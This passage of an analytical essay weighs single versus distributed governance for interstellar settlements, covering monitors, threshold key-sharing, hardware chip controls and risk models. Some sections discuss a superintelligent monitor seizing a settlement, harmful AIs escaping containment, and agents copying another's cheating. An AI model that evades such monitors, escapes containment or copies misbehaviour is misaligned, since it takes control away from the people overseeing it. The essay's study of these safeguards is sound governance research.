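Stone's list of requirements for preventing galaxy-wide disasters seemed to call for something like God. Watts replied in the comments that making God would be a bad solution, and proposed "a more distributed machine intelligence system" instead. The system would check that nobody was trying to cause a disaster such as vacuum decay, and would instantly delete any other information it gathered. It could do little itself beyond alerting others. Watts wanted any use of force to be fairer than under centralised surveillance, but did not explain how that would work.

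When Stone quoted the proposal in February 2026, he offered it as an option in case neither a strong enforcer nor pressure from neighbours could keep settlements below an energy cap. He thought it could expose a plot long before anyone began building the equipment. That partly answers his earlier doubt that help would arrive in time. If the nearest help is five light years away and travels at a tenth of the speed of light, it arrives 55 years after the alarm is sent. An alarm alone is therefore enough only against projects that take longer than that to complete.

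Watts also worried that enforcement might eventually have to be very powerful and very local, which would make privacy hard to preserve. In that case, Watts hoped for a machine built so that it could do nothing except prevent superweapons. Local police would run it, knowing that other worlds might bomb or invade a place that couldn't prove it had such a machine. Scrutiny could also vary with the danger, so that a world of peasant farmers could keep its diaries private while a company with automated laboratories would be watched much more closely.

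Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes a much stronger monitor. Every probe leaving the solar system would carry a superintelligent "nightwatchman" that stayed more powerful than anyone in the settlement the probe founded. The nightwatchman would enforce a short universal code against seizing others' property, destroying the universe or creating astronomical suffering, and would let further probes leave only if they carried a copy of it. Forethought would probably oppose the idea if nobody could guarantee that the nightwatchman would enforce only this code.

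Both proposals put a monitor on site, but Watts's may be too weak to stop anything, and Forethought's nightwatchman could take over the settlement if it went wrong. Dividing the nightwatchman's powers among several machines and groups of people would keep force available nearby without letting any one of them control all of it.

### What has to work without outside help

Such a system needs at least five parts:

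| Part | What it does | Contact it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Notices signs of forbidden activity | None outside the site |
| Halt | Cuts power or locks equipment for a limited time | None outside the site |
| Approval | Allows a dangerous activity to begin | Several sites, close enough to reply in time |
| Public record | Shows who approved or halted what | None to make an entry, but copies must go to other sites |
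| Rule changes | Alter what the other parts enforce | Every site, though this can take decades |

Detection and halting must work without outside contact because an attacker would probably begin by cutting the links. *Resourced Authority* (2026) applies this principle to present-day AI agents. In a slow process, a governing body signs licences that each set a computing budget and an expiry date. In a fast process, the chip counts the computing an agent uses and stops it at the limit, without contacting anyone. The expiry date also sets in advance how long an isolated site may keep acting on old information instead of waiting. A settlement would presumably exempt its air supply from these limits.

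Detection is easiest when a dangerous activity looks physically different from a harmless one. An experiment that needs a star's worth of energy would be hard to hide, but harmful and harmless software are much harder to tell apart. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) points out that a chip searching for security flaws can't determine whether its user wants to repair them or exploit them. Watts's monitor therefore seems better suited to vacuum decay than to dangerous software.

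Monitoring for rare offences also produces many false alarms. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, in data centres whose operators weren't trying to hide it. Suppose a monitor identified forbidden projects with the same accuracy, and one project in 1,000 were forbidden. Out of 100,000 projects, it would catch 95 of the 100 forbidden ones and flag 4,995 innocent ones, so about 98% of its alarms would be false. Someone would have to examine the flagged projects, and the monitor couldn't delete its data on them until then.

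Deletion also prevents anyone from later checking whether the monitor overlooked something. One remedy is to keep a checksum of the data in the public record. The owner keeps the data and, if an investigation opens, must produce a file that matches the checksum.

A similar public record already protects websites. In 2011 intruders at the Dutch company DigiNotar issued false security certificates for Google and other websites. Google engineers then developed Certificate Transparency, a set of public logs in which nobody can alter or remove an old entry without leaving evidence. The logs can't stop a company from issuing a false certificate, but they let a website's real owner find it. Between stars, such logs would be useful mainly for deterrence and investigation. A captured site could rewrite its own log, but it couldn't recall copies it had already sent to its neighbours.

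A site that can halt a project on its own can also abuse that power. A sensible rule might let any site stop a project for 30 days, after which the project resumes unless two more sites agree to extend the halt. Thirty days is plenty of time to settle a dispute within one star system, but too short for an appeal to another system.

The procedure for changing the rules is the most attractive target for attack. *Resourced Authority* makes this point about the key that signs licences, since whoever holds it *is* the governing authority. It proposes dividing the key among several parties.

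### Approval by any three of five sites

The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method for dividing a key in 1979. For five sites of which any three can act, it works like this:

1. Treat the key as a number, and draw a parabola that crosses the vertical axis at that number.
2. Give each site a different point on the parabola.
3. When three sites combine their points, only one parabola fits, and it reveals the key.

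For every possible key, a different parabola passes through the same two points, so two sites' points together reveal nothing about the key. Real systems use a form of arithmetic that makes this exactly true. Newer methods let three sites sign a document jointly without ever assembling the key, so the whole key is never in one place for a thief to steal.

The internet's naming system uses a similar safeguard. About four times a year, at least three of seven trusted people must meet at a secure facility to activate the master key that protects the system's top level. They use it to sign other keys for the coming months, and computers around the world check those signatures without contacting any of the seven.

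Suppose attackers capture each of five sites independently with a probability of 10%. The chance that they hold at least three is:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.9%

A single approving site would have had a 10% chance of capture. But captured sites can also refuse to approve anything, and a higher threshold makes that easier:

| Approvals needed | Chance that captured sites can approve anything | Chance that captured sites can block everything |
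|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

A higher threshold for approval makes sense where a wrong approval could destroy a star system and a wrong refusal would only delay an experiment. A lower one would be better for repairs to the water supply.

These figures change greatly if the sites share a weakness. If there is a 5% chance of a shared flaw that compromises all five, the chance of a false approval under the three-of-five rule rises from 0.9% to about 5.8%. Requiring all five approvals would reduce it only to 5.0%. When a shared flaw is the main danger, making the sites more different from one another helps much more than adding votes.

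According to Forethought, having more nightwatchman designs also makes it more likely that one of them is flawed, and a single rogue star system might be enough to destroy the others. Suppose there are five designs, each with a 5% chance of a serious flaw, and each guards a fifth of the settlements alone. The chance that at least one design is flawed is 23%. If every settlement instead has one monitor of each design and requires three to agree, the chance that flawed designs form a majority is about 0.12%. Voting on site therefore removes much of the risk, but each settlement then needs five monitors.

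The 0.12% figure is based on the optimistic assumption that different designs fail independently. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of a program that different people had written to the same specification. The versions failed on the same inputs much more often than expected by chance, apparently because some parts of the problem were hard for everyone.

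Distance also limits how quickly a request can be approved, because approval has to wait for the third vote. Suppose the five sites are on Earth, the Moon, Mars, and planets at Alpha Centauri and ten light years from Earth. A request from Earth gets its third vote from Mars within 6 to 44 minutes. A request from Alpha Centauri has to wait almost nine years, because the two nearest other voters are in the solar system. Sites light years apart can't form one working quorum for anything urgent, so each star system needs its own. Five sites spread as widely as the Sun's planets could normally answer one another within a day.

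But sites around one star are also easier for one group to capture together, so they may be the least independent. Sites around other stars could still vote on decisions that can wait a decade, such as a permanent change to the rules or the launch of a ship that will travel for a century.

### Many authorities under common rules

Political scientists have studied systems with many authorities for decades. In 1961 Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren used the word "polycentric" for American metropolitan areas where many formally independent bodies provided public services. *The Internet Transition*, an essay on governing the internet, quotes a later definition of polycentricity as "many decision centers having limited and autonomous prerogatives" under overarching rules. The essay's main point is that global governance need not be central. A central authority works best when it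 can get every relevant measurement, work out the best plan and direct everyone to follow it, which an authority light years away can't do.

In the early 1970s Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues tested whether such arrangements perform well by comparing policing in small independent towns near Indianapolis with policing in similar neighbourhoods inside the city. The small towns' police generally served residents at least as well as the city department. Her later work found that larger organisations had advantages in some support services, such as crime laboratories. Different tasks suited different scales, and the same seems likely for a system in which halts are local but rule changes are not.

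Ostrom's 1990 book *Governing the Commons* described communities that had managed shared water, forests and fisheries for generations. In some Spanish irrigation systems, farmers took water in turn. A farmer whose turn was ending might want to keep the gate open longer, but the next farmer was already waiting beside it. Monitoring took almost no extra effort because it was part of using the canal. Settlements that shared a power supply or a launch site could build in their rules the same way, so that they monitored each other as they used it.

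Her cases are much weaker evidence that such a system could prevent galaxy-wide disasters. The farmers' offences were small and frequent, penalties usually started low and rose for repeat offenders, and communities could revise a rule that failed. A society guarding against vacuum decay could not learn from repeated failures in this way. The farmers could also see one another, whereas neighbours around different stars would see only what had happened years earlier.

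### Rules that work like crash barriers

*Is Decentralized AI Governable?* (Hu and Rong, 2026) makes a philosophical case for building rules into infrastructure. It concerns AI agents that run on networks nobody owns, pay for their own computing and may have no identifiable operator. Ordinary law works by setting rules for people and punishing those who break them. That fails if nobody can find the person responsible, or if that person can't change the system. In 2024, a Dutch court sentenced a developer of Tornado Cash, a service that hides the origin of cryptocurrency, to more than five years in prison, but the code kept running.

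Hu and Rong therefore distinguish policy, which instructs people, from protocol, which determines what actions are possible. A crash barrier, for example, works like a protocol because it stops a car whatever the driver intends. The argument also applies to a distant settlement, where an order from Earth would arrive years late but a protocol would already be in place.

Hu and Rong's examples are two draft standards for the Ethereum blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers maintain. One sets up registries through which only registered agents can be discovered or build a reputation. The other holds a payment until an evaluator has confirmed the work. Neither draft was mature or widely deployed when they wrote in May. Both apply only to agents that take part, and an agent could move to a more permissive network. Connected Places describes the wider problem that a protocol can't require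 anyone to keep participating or stop them from accumulating power in neighbouring layers.

Hu and Rong set four conditions that such governance must meet if it is to be more than the unaccountable power of engineers. For monitors in a distant settlement, these would raise the following questions:

| Condition | Question for the settlement |
|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Did people who live under the monitors authorise them, or only their ancestors on Earth? |
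| Contestability | Can residents challenge a rule and get it changed? |
| Transparency | Can they understand what the rules do and why, as well as read the code? |
| Non-domination | Can any designer, owner or operator use the monitors to rule arbitrarily? |

Contestability can conflict with non-domination, because a rule that residents can change easily is also easy for a demagogue or an AI to change. Hu and Rong suggest balancing stability against the need for correction through upgrade procedures and sunset clauses, under which a rule lapses unless people renew it. A three-of-five vote helps with non-domination but does not provide legitimacy if the settlers never chose the five voters. Hu and Rong accept that no existing proposal meets all four conditions.

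### Governance functions in AI chips

AI chips are where engineers have come closest to building such rules into hardware. Petrie and colleagues propose a "flexible hardware-enabled guarantee", or flexHEG. It would work as follows:

1. A sealed enclosure holds the AI chip and a small "guarantee processor", through which all data entering or leaving the chip must pass.
2. The guarantee processor can check the chip's work against a set of rules and sign statements about it, such as "this model used less than a certain amount of computing".
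3. If anyone tampers with the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys and, optionally, destroys the chip by blowing thousands of tiny fuses.
4. The guarantee processor blocks the chip unless it receives a signed firmware update regularly, perhaps every three months.

The chip's owner or a quorum of states could hold the power to sign updates. The device could also verify claims without enforcing anything, which Petrie and colleagues say would give states no new coercive power. They acknowledge that a global system for controlling computing could be badly abused, and they would require several major states to approve every rule.

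Regular updates would not let Earth control chips around other stars. Earth could send Alpha Centauri an update every three months, but each would take more than four years to arrive. News of a revolt there would take just as long to reach Earth. If Earth then stopped sending updates, those already on their way would keep the rebels' chips working until almost nine years after the revolt began. A quorum at Alpha Centauri would therefore have to sign the updates.

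No complete flexHEG exists. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes the modules as conceptual and recommends working in parallel on simpler measures such as offline licensing, in which a chip needs a valid licence but no live connection. Ansari rated 20 hardware-related measures by how close they were to use in April 2026. Several of them correspond to parts of a distributed system:

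| Function | How far it has got |
|---|---|
| Site inspections, cloud companies' usage records and refusal of service | Usable now |
| Checking a chip's location by signal delay | Nvidia has built an optional version |
| Proving what software a chip is running | Commercial versions exist, but not ones secure enough for rival states |
| Tamper-resistant counting of a chip's computations | Needs research |
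| Off-switches that act when a licence expires | Need research |
| Approval of a training run by several governments | No prototype |

The light-speed limit helps regulators check a chip's location. A trusted server sends the chip a coded challenge and times the answer. If the answer takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,500 km away, since light couldn't have made a longer round trip in that time. Smugglers can make a chip look further away by delaying its answer, but they can't make it look nearer unless they steal its key. Customers can choose whether to install Nvidia's version, according to The Decoder, which cites a Reuters report.

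American lawmakers are considering whether to make such checks compulsory under the Chip Security Act. The chip industry's association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia told him it could do the tracking (Newsroom America, 2026, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*). *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a non-expert's reading of the March committee text, describes location signals as one of about four options from which the Commerce Department would choose. Rehman criticises another option, periodic inspection, because an owner who expects inspectors can move the evidence first.

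Small demonstrations have covered more than location. The Future of Life Institute and the start-up Mithril Security built a proof of concept in which secure hardware protects a valuable AI model leased to an untrusted customer. The most detailed off-switch design, which has not been built, would spread thousands of small security blocks across a chip, each of which would stop part of the chip when its licence ran out. According to Ansari, 10,000 blocks would take up less than 1% of a leading Nvidia chip, and an attacker would have to defeat a large number of them.

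Experts disagree about approval by signature, the closest counterpart to the three-of-five rule. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rated the approval of individual computing jobs as moderately feasible within two to five years. Ansari placed joint approval of training runs in the lowest category, "speculative". The ratings differ partly because one verifier's signature is simpler to arrange than several governments' signatures. Ansari notes that nobody has settled how to manage the keys or what should happen when a signatory doesn't respond. Between stars, signatories would normally take years to respond.

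Physical security may be harder still. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns of severe, unsolved weaknesses in chips' security features, and notes that fixing a flaw could mean replacing millions of expensive chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) explores an alternative that would leave the chips unchanged, which is to monitor the link between a whole data centre and the outside world. The monitoring equipment should be easier to replace than the chips, but the chips' activity would have to be inferred from the traffic.

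Even a secure design would take years to spread. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, and another four years for enough chips to include it. Meanwhile, older chips would keep running with few or no guarantees, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out. A new settlement would have an advantage because its founders could put the safeguards into every machine from the start.

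Keeping states in an agreement would be harder. Petrie and colleagues accept that any state able to make chips could gradually leave by making ones without guarantee processors. In their simple model, states would keep to the agreement if defectors had at most a 75% chance of winning the resulting race, the race carried at least a 10% risk of catastrophe, and victory was no more than about 1.5 times as good as the agreement. At those limits, if losing is worth nothing, defection is worth about 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or 1.01 times the agreement, which is roughly break-even. A settlement whose neighbours wouldn't notice its defection for years might have a 95% chance of winning, which would raise the figure to 1.28.

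Inspectors on Earth have few factories to watch, since fewer than two dozen facilities made advanced chips in 2023, according to Ansari. A settlement around another star would have to make its own chips, so the common rules would last there only while its factories kept building the rules into them. Local monitors would have to watch those factories more closely than almost anything else.

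## When would distributed governance do worse than a single controller?

Suppose the monitors at each settlement's chip factory have a one-in-a-million chance per century of missing something serious. A million settlements would then average about one lapse a century. The neighbours can probably cope with a lapse that lets someone make a few thousand unlicensed chips. But if it lets someone trigger vacuum decay, everyone dies, even if every other settlement kept the rules.

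The three-of-five rule works well against attackers who have to capture several sites. It helps much less if one site can bypass the rule and cause a disaster alone, because each extra site is another chance for that to happen.

### One failure anywhere

This is the basis of Stone's claim that interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future, and the reason his six requirements for a governance system are so demanding. If each of *n* settlements has a chance *q* per century of destroying everyone, the probability that civilisation survives *t* centuries is:

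(1 − *q*)^(*nt*)

However small *q* is, this falls towards zero as the number of settlements and centuries grows. Stone thinks the most likely culprit is someone who wants to end suffering across the galaxy, but the calculation is the same for any motive.

The argument assumes that *q* doesn't fall over time. If the total risk were 1% in the first century and fell by a tenth each century after that, civilisation would have about a 90% chance of surviving indefinitely. Expansion makes such a decline harder. As long as the number of settlements doubles every century, the risk from each one has to more than halve each century for the total to fall.

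In a comment on Stone's post, Ord offered a simple model that includes the benefits of expansion too. Each planet has a 10% chance per century of destroying itself and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying every planet. As long as one planet survives the century, its people can resettle the others. The total risk per century with *n* planets is then roughly:

0.1^*n* + 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^*n*

| Planets | Chance that all destroy themselves in the same century | Chance that one destroys them all | Total risk per century |
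|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.0001% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 0.0002% | 1% |
| 6 | 0.0001% | 0.0006% | 0.0007% |
| 1,000 | practically zero | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | practically zero | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | practically zero | 63% | 63% |

The first few planets serve as backups and make civilisation much safer. Total risk is lowest at about six planets. After that, each new planet adds more danger than protection, and a civilisation with more than about 105,000 planets is at greater risk than if it had stayed on one.

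On these figures, six planets would last about 14 million years on average and a million planets about a century. That is roughly 860,000 planet-centuries for the small civilisation and a million for the large one, so the expansion would add little. Ord recognised that, in the worst case, settling more star systems might bring no expected gain.

He called the model "overly simple" and its numbers arbitrary. It gives every planet the same constant risks, treats their failures as independent, and assumes that a disaster of the second kind reaches everyone. But the general pattern doesn't depend much on the numbers. If disasters that destroy everyone were a thousand times rarer, the safest number of planets would rise only from six to nine.

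The definition of a "planet" in the model matters more. Ord suspects that the risk grows with the number of independently governed star systems rather than with population, because a well-governed system is less dangerous than its most reckless citizen. With 100 billion such systems, keeping the total risk to 1% per century would require each system's risk to be one in ten trillion per century. The true probability has to be that low, but nobody needs to be that certain that it is.

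Ord suggests making almost all settlements incapable of causing such a disaster. Some might have no people, while others could be low-tech utopias or virtual worlds whose inhabitants can't affect anything outside. This would greatly reduce the number of settlements that count in the model. It would also require somebody to keep billions of settlements from developing further, which is a large power to give either a single controller or a shared system of monitors.

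### Are such disasters possible?

Stone gave his own rough odds for ten kinds of disaster. None was certain both to be possible and to destroy a civilisation that spanned the galaxy. These four are the most relevant to governance:

| Disaster | Chance that it is possible | Chance that it would destroy a galactic civilisation | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuum decay | 50% | 100% | Nature may allow it without anyone being able to cause it |
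| Strange matter, a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter on contact | 20% | 80% | A very advanced civilisation could probably contain it |
| Self-replicating machines | 100% | 75% | Others might detect and destroy them in time |
| Hostile superintelligence | 100% | 80% | Defence may beat attack |

Finnveden pointed out that Stone's 50% figure for vacuum decay came from a survey question about whether it was possible in principle, and that respondents thought it much less likely that anyone could induce it. Stone replied that sufficiently advanced technology could induce anything the laws of physics permit. Finnveden gave the counterexample of a black hole of 10¹⁰⁰ kilograms, which physics can describe but nobody could build, because the observable universe contains only about 10⁵³ kilograms.

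Another commenter thought that a civilisation with a swarm of structures around even one star would be almost invulnerable unless current physics was badly wrong. If so, interstellar travel carries only a small risk of total disaster, and Stone's title is too strong. Stone explained that by "probably" he meant just over 50%.

These doubts limit the result of Ord's model. Physics determines whether anyone can trigger vacuum decay, so the answer is the same for every settlement. If there is a 5% chance that it can be done, the total risk from it can't exceed 5%, however many settlements there are. Someone who thinks such disasters are almost certainly impossible therefore has little reason to accept a single controller to prevent them.

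### Can careful actors keep up with careless ones?

If a star system is defended too well for anyone to conquer, nobody can rescue its inhabitants either, a drawback Aviel Parrack raised in the same discussion. A breakaway settlement could torture people for millennia without its neighbours being able to stop it. A single controller with monitors already on site might prevent this.

Competition could also change what settlements value, even if none of them attacks another. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* uses the term "evolutionary future" for a future that competition pushes in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. The spread of farming may be an example. Early farmers were less well nourished and had more disease than hunter-gatherers, but their land fed more people, so they tended to win territorial conflicts. Over thousands of years, nearly everyone became a farmer.

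The philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates two kinds of harmful competition in his 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?* In an arms race, both sides would prefer smaller arsenals, so an enforceable agreement helps both. But some agents, which Carlsmith calls "locusts", might want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. They might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner, and no agreement could help, because they want what others see as waste. Agents might also gain an advantage by lying freely, having no frail humans to protect, or not caring whether their successors share their values.

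Wei Dai, a programmer who has long written about AI risk on LessWrong, argued there that only a singleton could prevent this kind of loss. The argument runs as follows:

1. AI capabilities arrive in bursts, and each new design needs new safety work that people can't do much in advance.
2. People who want to pass on complicated values wait for that work before they use the new system.
3. People with short horizons, or with values that are easy to specify, use it at once.
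4. Because AIs are easy to copy, even a short delay lets the careless take over much of the economy.
5. Secure property rights don't solve the problem, since careful people could keep everything they own while nearly all new wealth went to others.

Suppose the two groups start out equal, and each generation of AI shrinks the careful group by 10% relative to the other. After 20 generations, the careful group has about 11% of the total, and after 50 it has about 0.5%. These figures assume the delay never gets shorter. If the loss were 10% in the first generation and halved in each one after that, the careful group would keep about 45% indefinitely.

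Christiano objected in the same exchange that a singleton can reduce any technological risk by blocking the technology, but that doesn't make it the only remedy. He also asked what evidence there was, beyond intuition and a few examples, that the safety work would always lag so badly. Assadi lists strong coordination among many powers as one alternative to a world government, and a defensive advantage large enough for each power to ignore its competitors as another. If world government and these two alternatives each had a 50% chance of appearing, given that the earlier ones had not, there would be a 12.5% chance of having none of them.

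Wei Dai's argument is therefore a good reason to limit competition somewhat, but not necessarily to have a single controller. Carlsmith agrees that the best futures probably need a lot of restraint, at least on locust-like agents. But a controller that suppresses every possible competitor may also suppress people who would have improved on its values. Carlsmith compares this danger to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because a prophecy said they would overthrow him.

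### One dominant AI or many

Millidge calls a future with one dominant AI "monotheism" and a future with many AIs of similar power "polytheism". Under monotheism, the developers must get the AI's goals right on the first attempt, because nobody can overrule it afterwards. They also have a strong reason to cut corners on safety, since whoever finishes second may get nothing.

With many AIs, people can learn from failures that aren't final. Millidge doubts that the alignment researchers of 2015 could have worked out how to align GPT-4 without seeing it or its predecessors. Developers instead went through several years of trial and error with earlier systems and found methods that worked fairly well. A flawed AI can also be like a criminal in a peaceful society, dangerous to some people but unable to take over as long as most others cooperate against it.

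But each additional AI is another chance for something to go wrong. Suppose every AI has a 20% chance of having seriously harmful goals. One dominant AI then carries a 20% risk of permanent disaster. With 100 AIs, about 20 will be harmful, and the outcome depends on how reliably the rest can contain each one:

| Chance of containing each harmful AI | Risk that at least one escapes control |
|---|---|
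| 90% | 87% |
| 99% | 18% |
| 99.9% | 2% |

In this example, many AIs are safer than one only if containment works at least about 98.9% of the time. The example also assumes that the AIs fail independently. Cheating spread through Vaid's networks of agents, which suggests that other AIs may copy one that misbehaves instead of containing it.

Like Hanson, Millidge expects competition to favour those who put everything into growth. Even random changes in an AI culture would mostly lead away from human interests, since few possible changes serve them. He also notes that security measures that stop a badly aligned AI from seizing power also stop a well-aligned one from removing dangerous rivals. Ordinary safety work therefore makes a world of many AIs more likely.

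### Distribution that hides a centre

A system with many sites can still depend on a single supplier. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers at airlines, hospitals and banks around the world. Those organisations had separate managers and budgets but had installed the same software. If every settlement accepts updates to its monitors from one supplier, whoever captures that supplier controls them all, much as a usurper on Earth could control a centralised system.

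Economists measure concentration by squaring each firm's share of a market, adding the squares and dividing 1 by the result. Suppose one supplier provides the monitors for 70 of 100 settlements, and 30 different suppliers serve one settlement each. By this measure, the market is about as concentrated as one with only two suppliers of equal size.

Technical standards can have a similar effect without a common owner. The Strategist, an Australian security think tank's website, argues that Chinese rules for AI become the default in practice where Chinese AI technology dominates a market. A settlement might likewise write its own laws while all its machines were built to obey another society's rules.

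The Cosmos Institute, which supports technologists interested in philosophy, made a broader version of this criticism in a 2026 essay, *When Decentralization Fails*. The essay criticises proposals to replace large AI companies with small, community-owned models. Somebody would have to pay for the computers, set the standards that let the models work together, and settle disputes between communities. Whoever did these jobs would have power over the rest. Within each community, the people who attended meetings would mostly be activists, academics and professional organisers, so a small, articulate group could take control.

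The essay still favours overlapping institutions with limited powers over a single controller, and draws on Ostrom's work on Spanish irrigation. In Valencia, local associations share out the water in each canal, while a water court that has met every Thursday for at least five centuries settles disputes. Similarly, a medical board could refuse to certify doctors who use unsafe AI tools, and insurers could charge those doctors more. These checks would make AI companies answer to several bodies, though the essay accepts that a few companies would still control the most powerful models.

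Some replies to the essay doubted that the local bodies would be strong enough. One reader argued that institutions can resist only if the people in them "can survive refusal". If they would lose their income or access by saying no, they will approve whatever the powerful company wants, and the result is "distributed fawning". Another worried about the opposite failure, in which experts call a technology unsafe because it threatens their jobs. A third saw the problem of the articulate minority in blockchain projects, where large investors and developers dominate votes open to every token holder.

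The first of these objections is especially serious for the three-of-five rule. Five sites may formally have separate votes, but if two of them depend on a third for fuel or spare parts, that third site effectively has three votes and can approve anything. Sites can also collude by trading votes to approve each other's dangerous projects. In either case, an outside observer would see a properly recorded majority.

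### What international institutions suggest

Governments already face a small version of this choice in deciding whether one international body should oversee AI. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, compared centralised and fragmented arrangements in trade, the environment and other fields. They found considerations on both sides:

| Consideration | What it favours | Example |
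|---|---|---|
| Influence over states | One body | Environmental negotiators avoided trade measures for fear of conflict with World Trade Organization rules |
| Cost of taking part | One body | Hundreds of environmental treaties, some of them overlapping, multiply meetings and reports |
| Speed of creation | Several bodies | The Kyoto Protocol took three years to negotiate and eight more to enter into force |
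| Ability to adapt | Several bodies | The International Labour Organization struggled to reform its rule-making in the 1990s |
| Getting powerful states to join | Several bodies | Negotiators weakened the Paris Agreement so that the United States could take part |
| Freedom to choose a forum | Either | Rich countries moved talks on intellectual property to bodies they preferred, but campaigners also left a stalled forum to get landmines banned |
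| Coordination | Either | Separate trade agreements eventually merged into one organisation, but it took decades |

Powerful interests could capture either arrangement. A single body gives lobbyists one target. With many bodies, powerful states and companies have an advantage because they can afford to send people to every meeting. Cihon and colleagues concluded that the design of a central body matters more than centralisation itself, and that locking in a bad one could be "a fate worse than fragmentation".

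They also noted that a fragmented system collapses completely only if all its institutions fail at once. This is an advantage for making rules, because one working body can still set a standard that others copy. But it doesn't protect against vacuum decay, because a single failure to prevent it is enough to cause disaster.

Later work mostly looks for ways to divide the tasks. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2024) proposes four kinds of institution: one to build expert consensus, one to set safety standards and perhaps monitor compliance, one to widen access to advanced AI, and one to bring leading safety researchers together. A Carnegie Endowment (2024) paper considers some fragmentation inevitable and pays more attention to how rivalry between states limits what they can build. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal* describes 2025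 as the year when attention shifted from global coherence to living with different national rules. Maas's later book, *Architectures of Global AI Governance*, warns that many approaches will be too static unless they adapt to changes in AI, international law and politics.

These cases are only loosely comparable to governing distant settlements, because states can meet within days and most of the failures in the table were harmful but reversible.

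### When each arrangement does better

How many actors can cause irreversible harm makes the biggest difference. Let *r* be the chance per century that a single controller itself brings about a permanent disaster, because someone captures it or its own goals are wrong. If *n* settlements each have a chance *q* of attempting something that would destroy everyone, and the two arrangements stop fractions *f*₁ (single controller) and *f*₂ (distributed system) of those attempts, the controller is safer roughly when:

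*nq*(*f*₁ − *f*₂) > *r*

Suppose *q* is one in a million and *r* is 1%. With fewer than 10,000 settlements, the controller is more dangerous even if it stops every attempt and the distributed system stops none. With a million settlements, the controller is safer if the share of attempts it stops is more than one percentage point higher than the distributed system's.

A single controller could keep settlements from opting out of the rules, which a distributed system might fail to do. But the controller's monitors would probably share one design and therefore the same flaws. Independence between sites matters in a distributed system too. If all its sites use the same supplier, the system has its own version of *r*, because one captured company could cause the same disaster as a captured centre. The system then has the weaknesses of a single controller without the power to make every settlement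 comply.

A single controller's speed is an advantage mainly over short distances. On Earth, it could order a worldwide shutdown in a fraction of a second, while a committee of governments might argue for weeks. At Alpha Centauri, either arrangement would rely on local machinery in an emergency. If the danger takes months to develop, several local sites have time to examine it and vote, so a distributed system loses little by being slower.

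Distributed governance does best against harms that people can repair. A settlement that ruins its economy or adopts a bad law can recover with its neighbours' help, and the others can learn from its mistake. If a single controller imposes the same bad law everywhere, there may be no better-run settlement to learn from and nobody able to overrule the controller.
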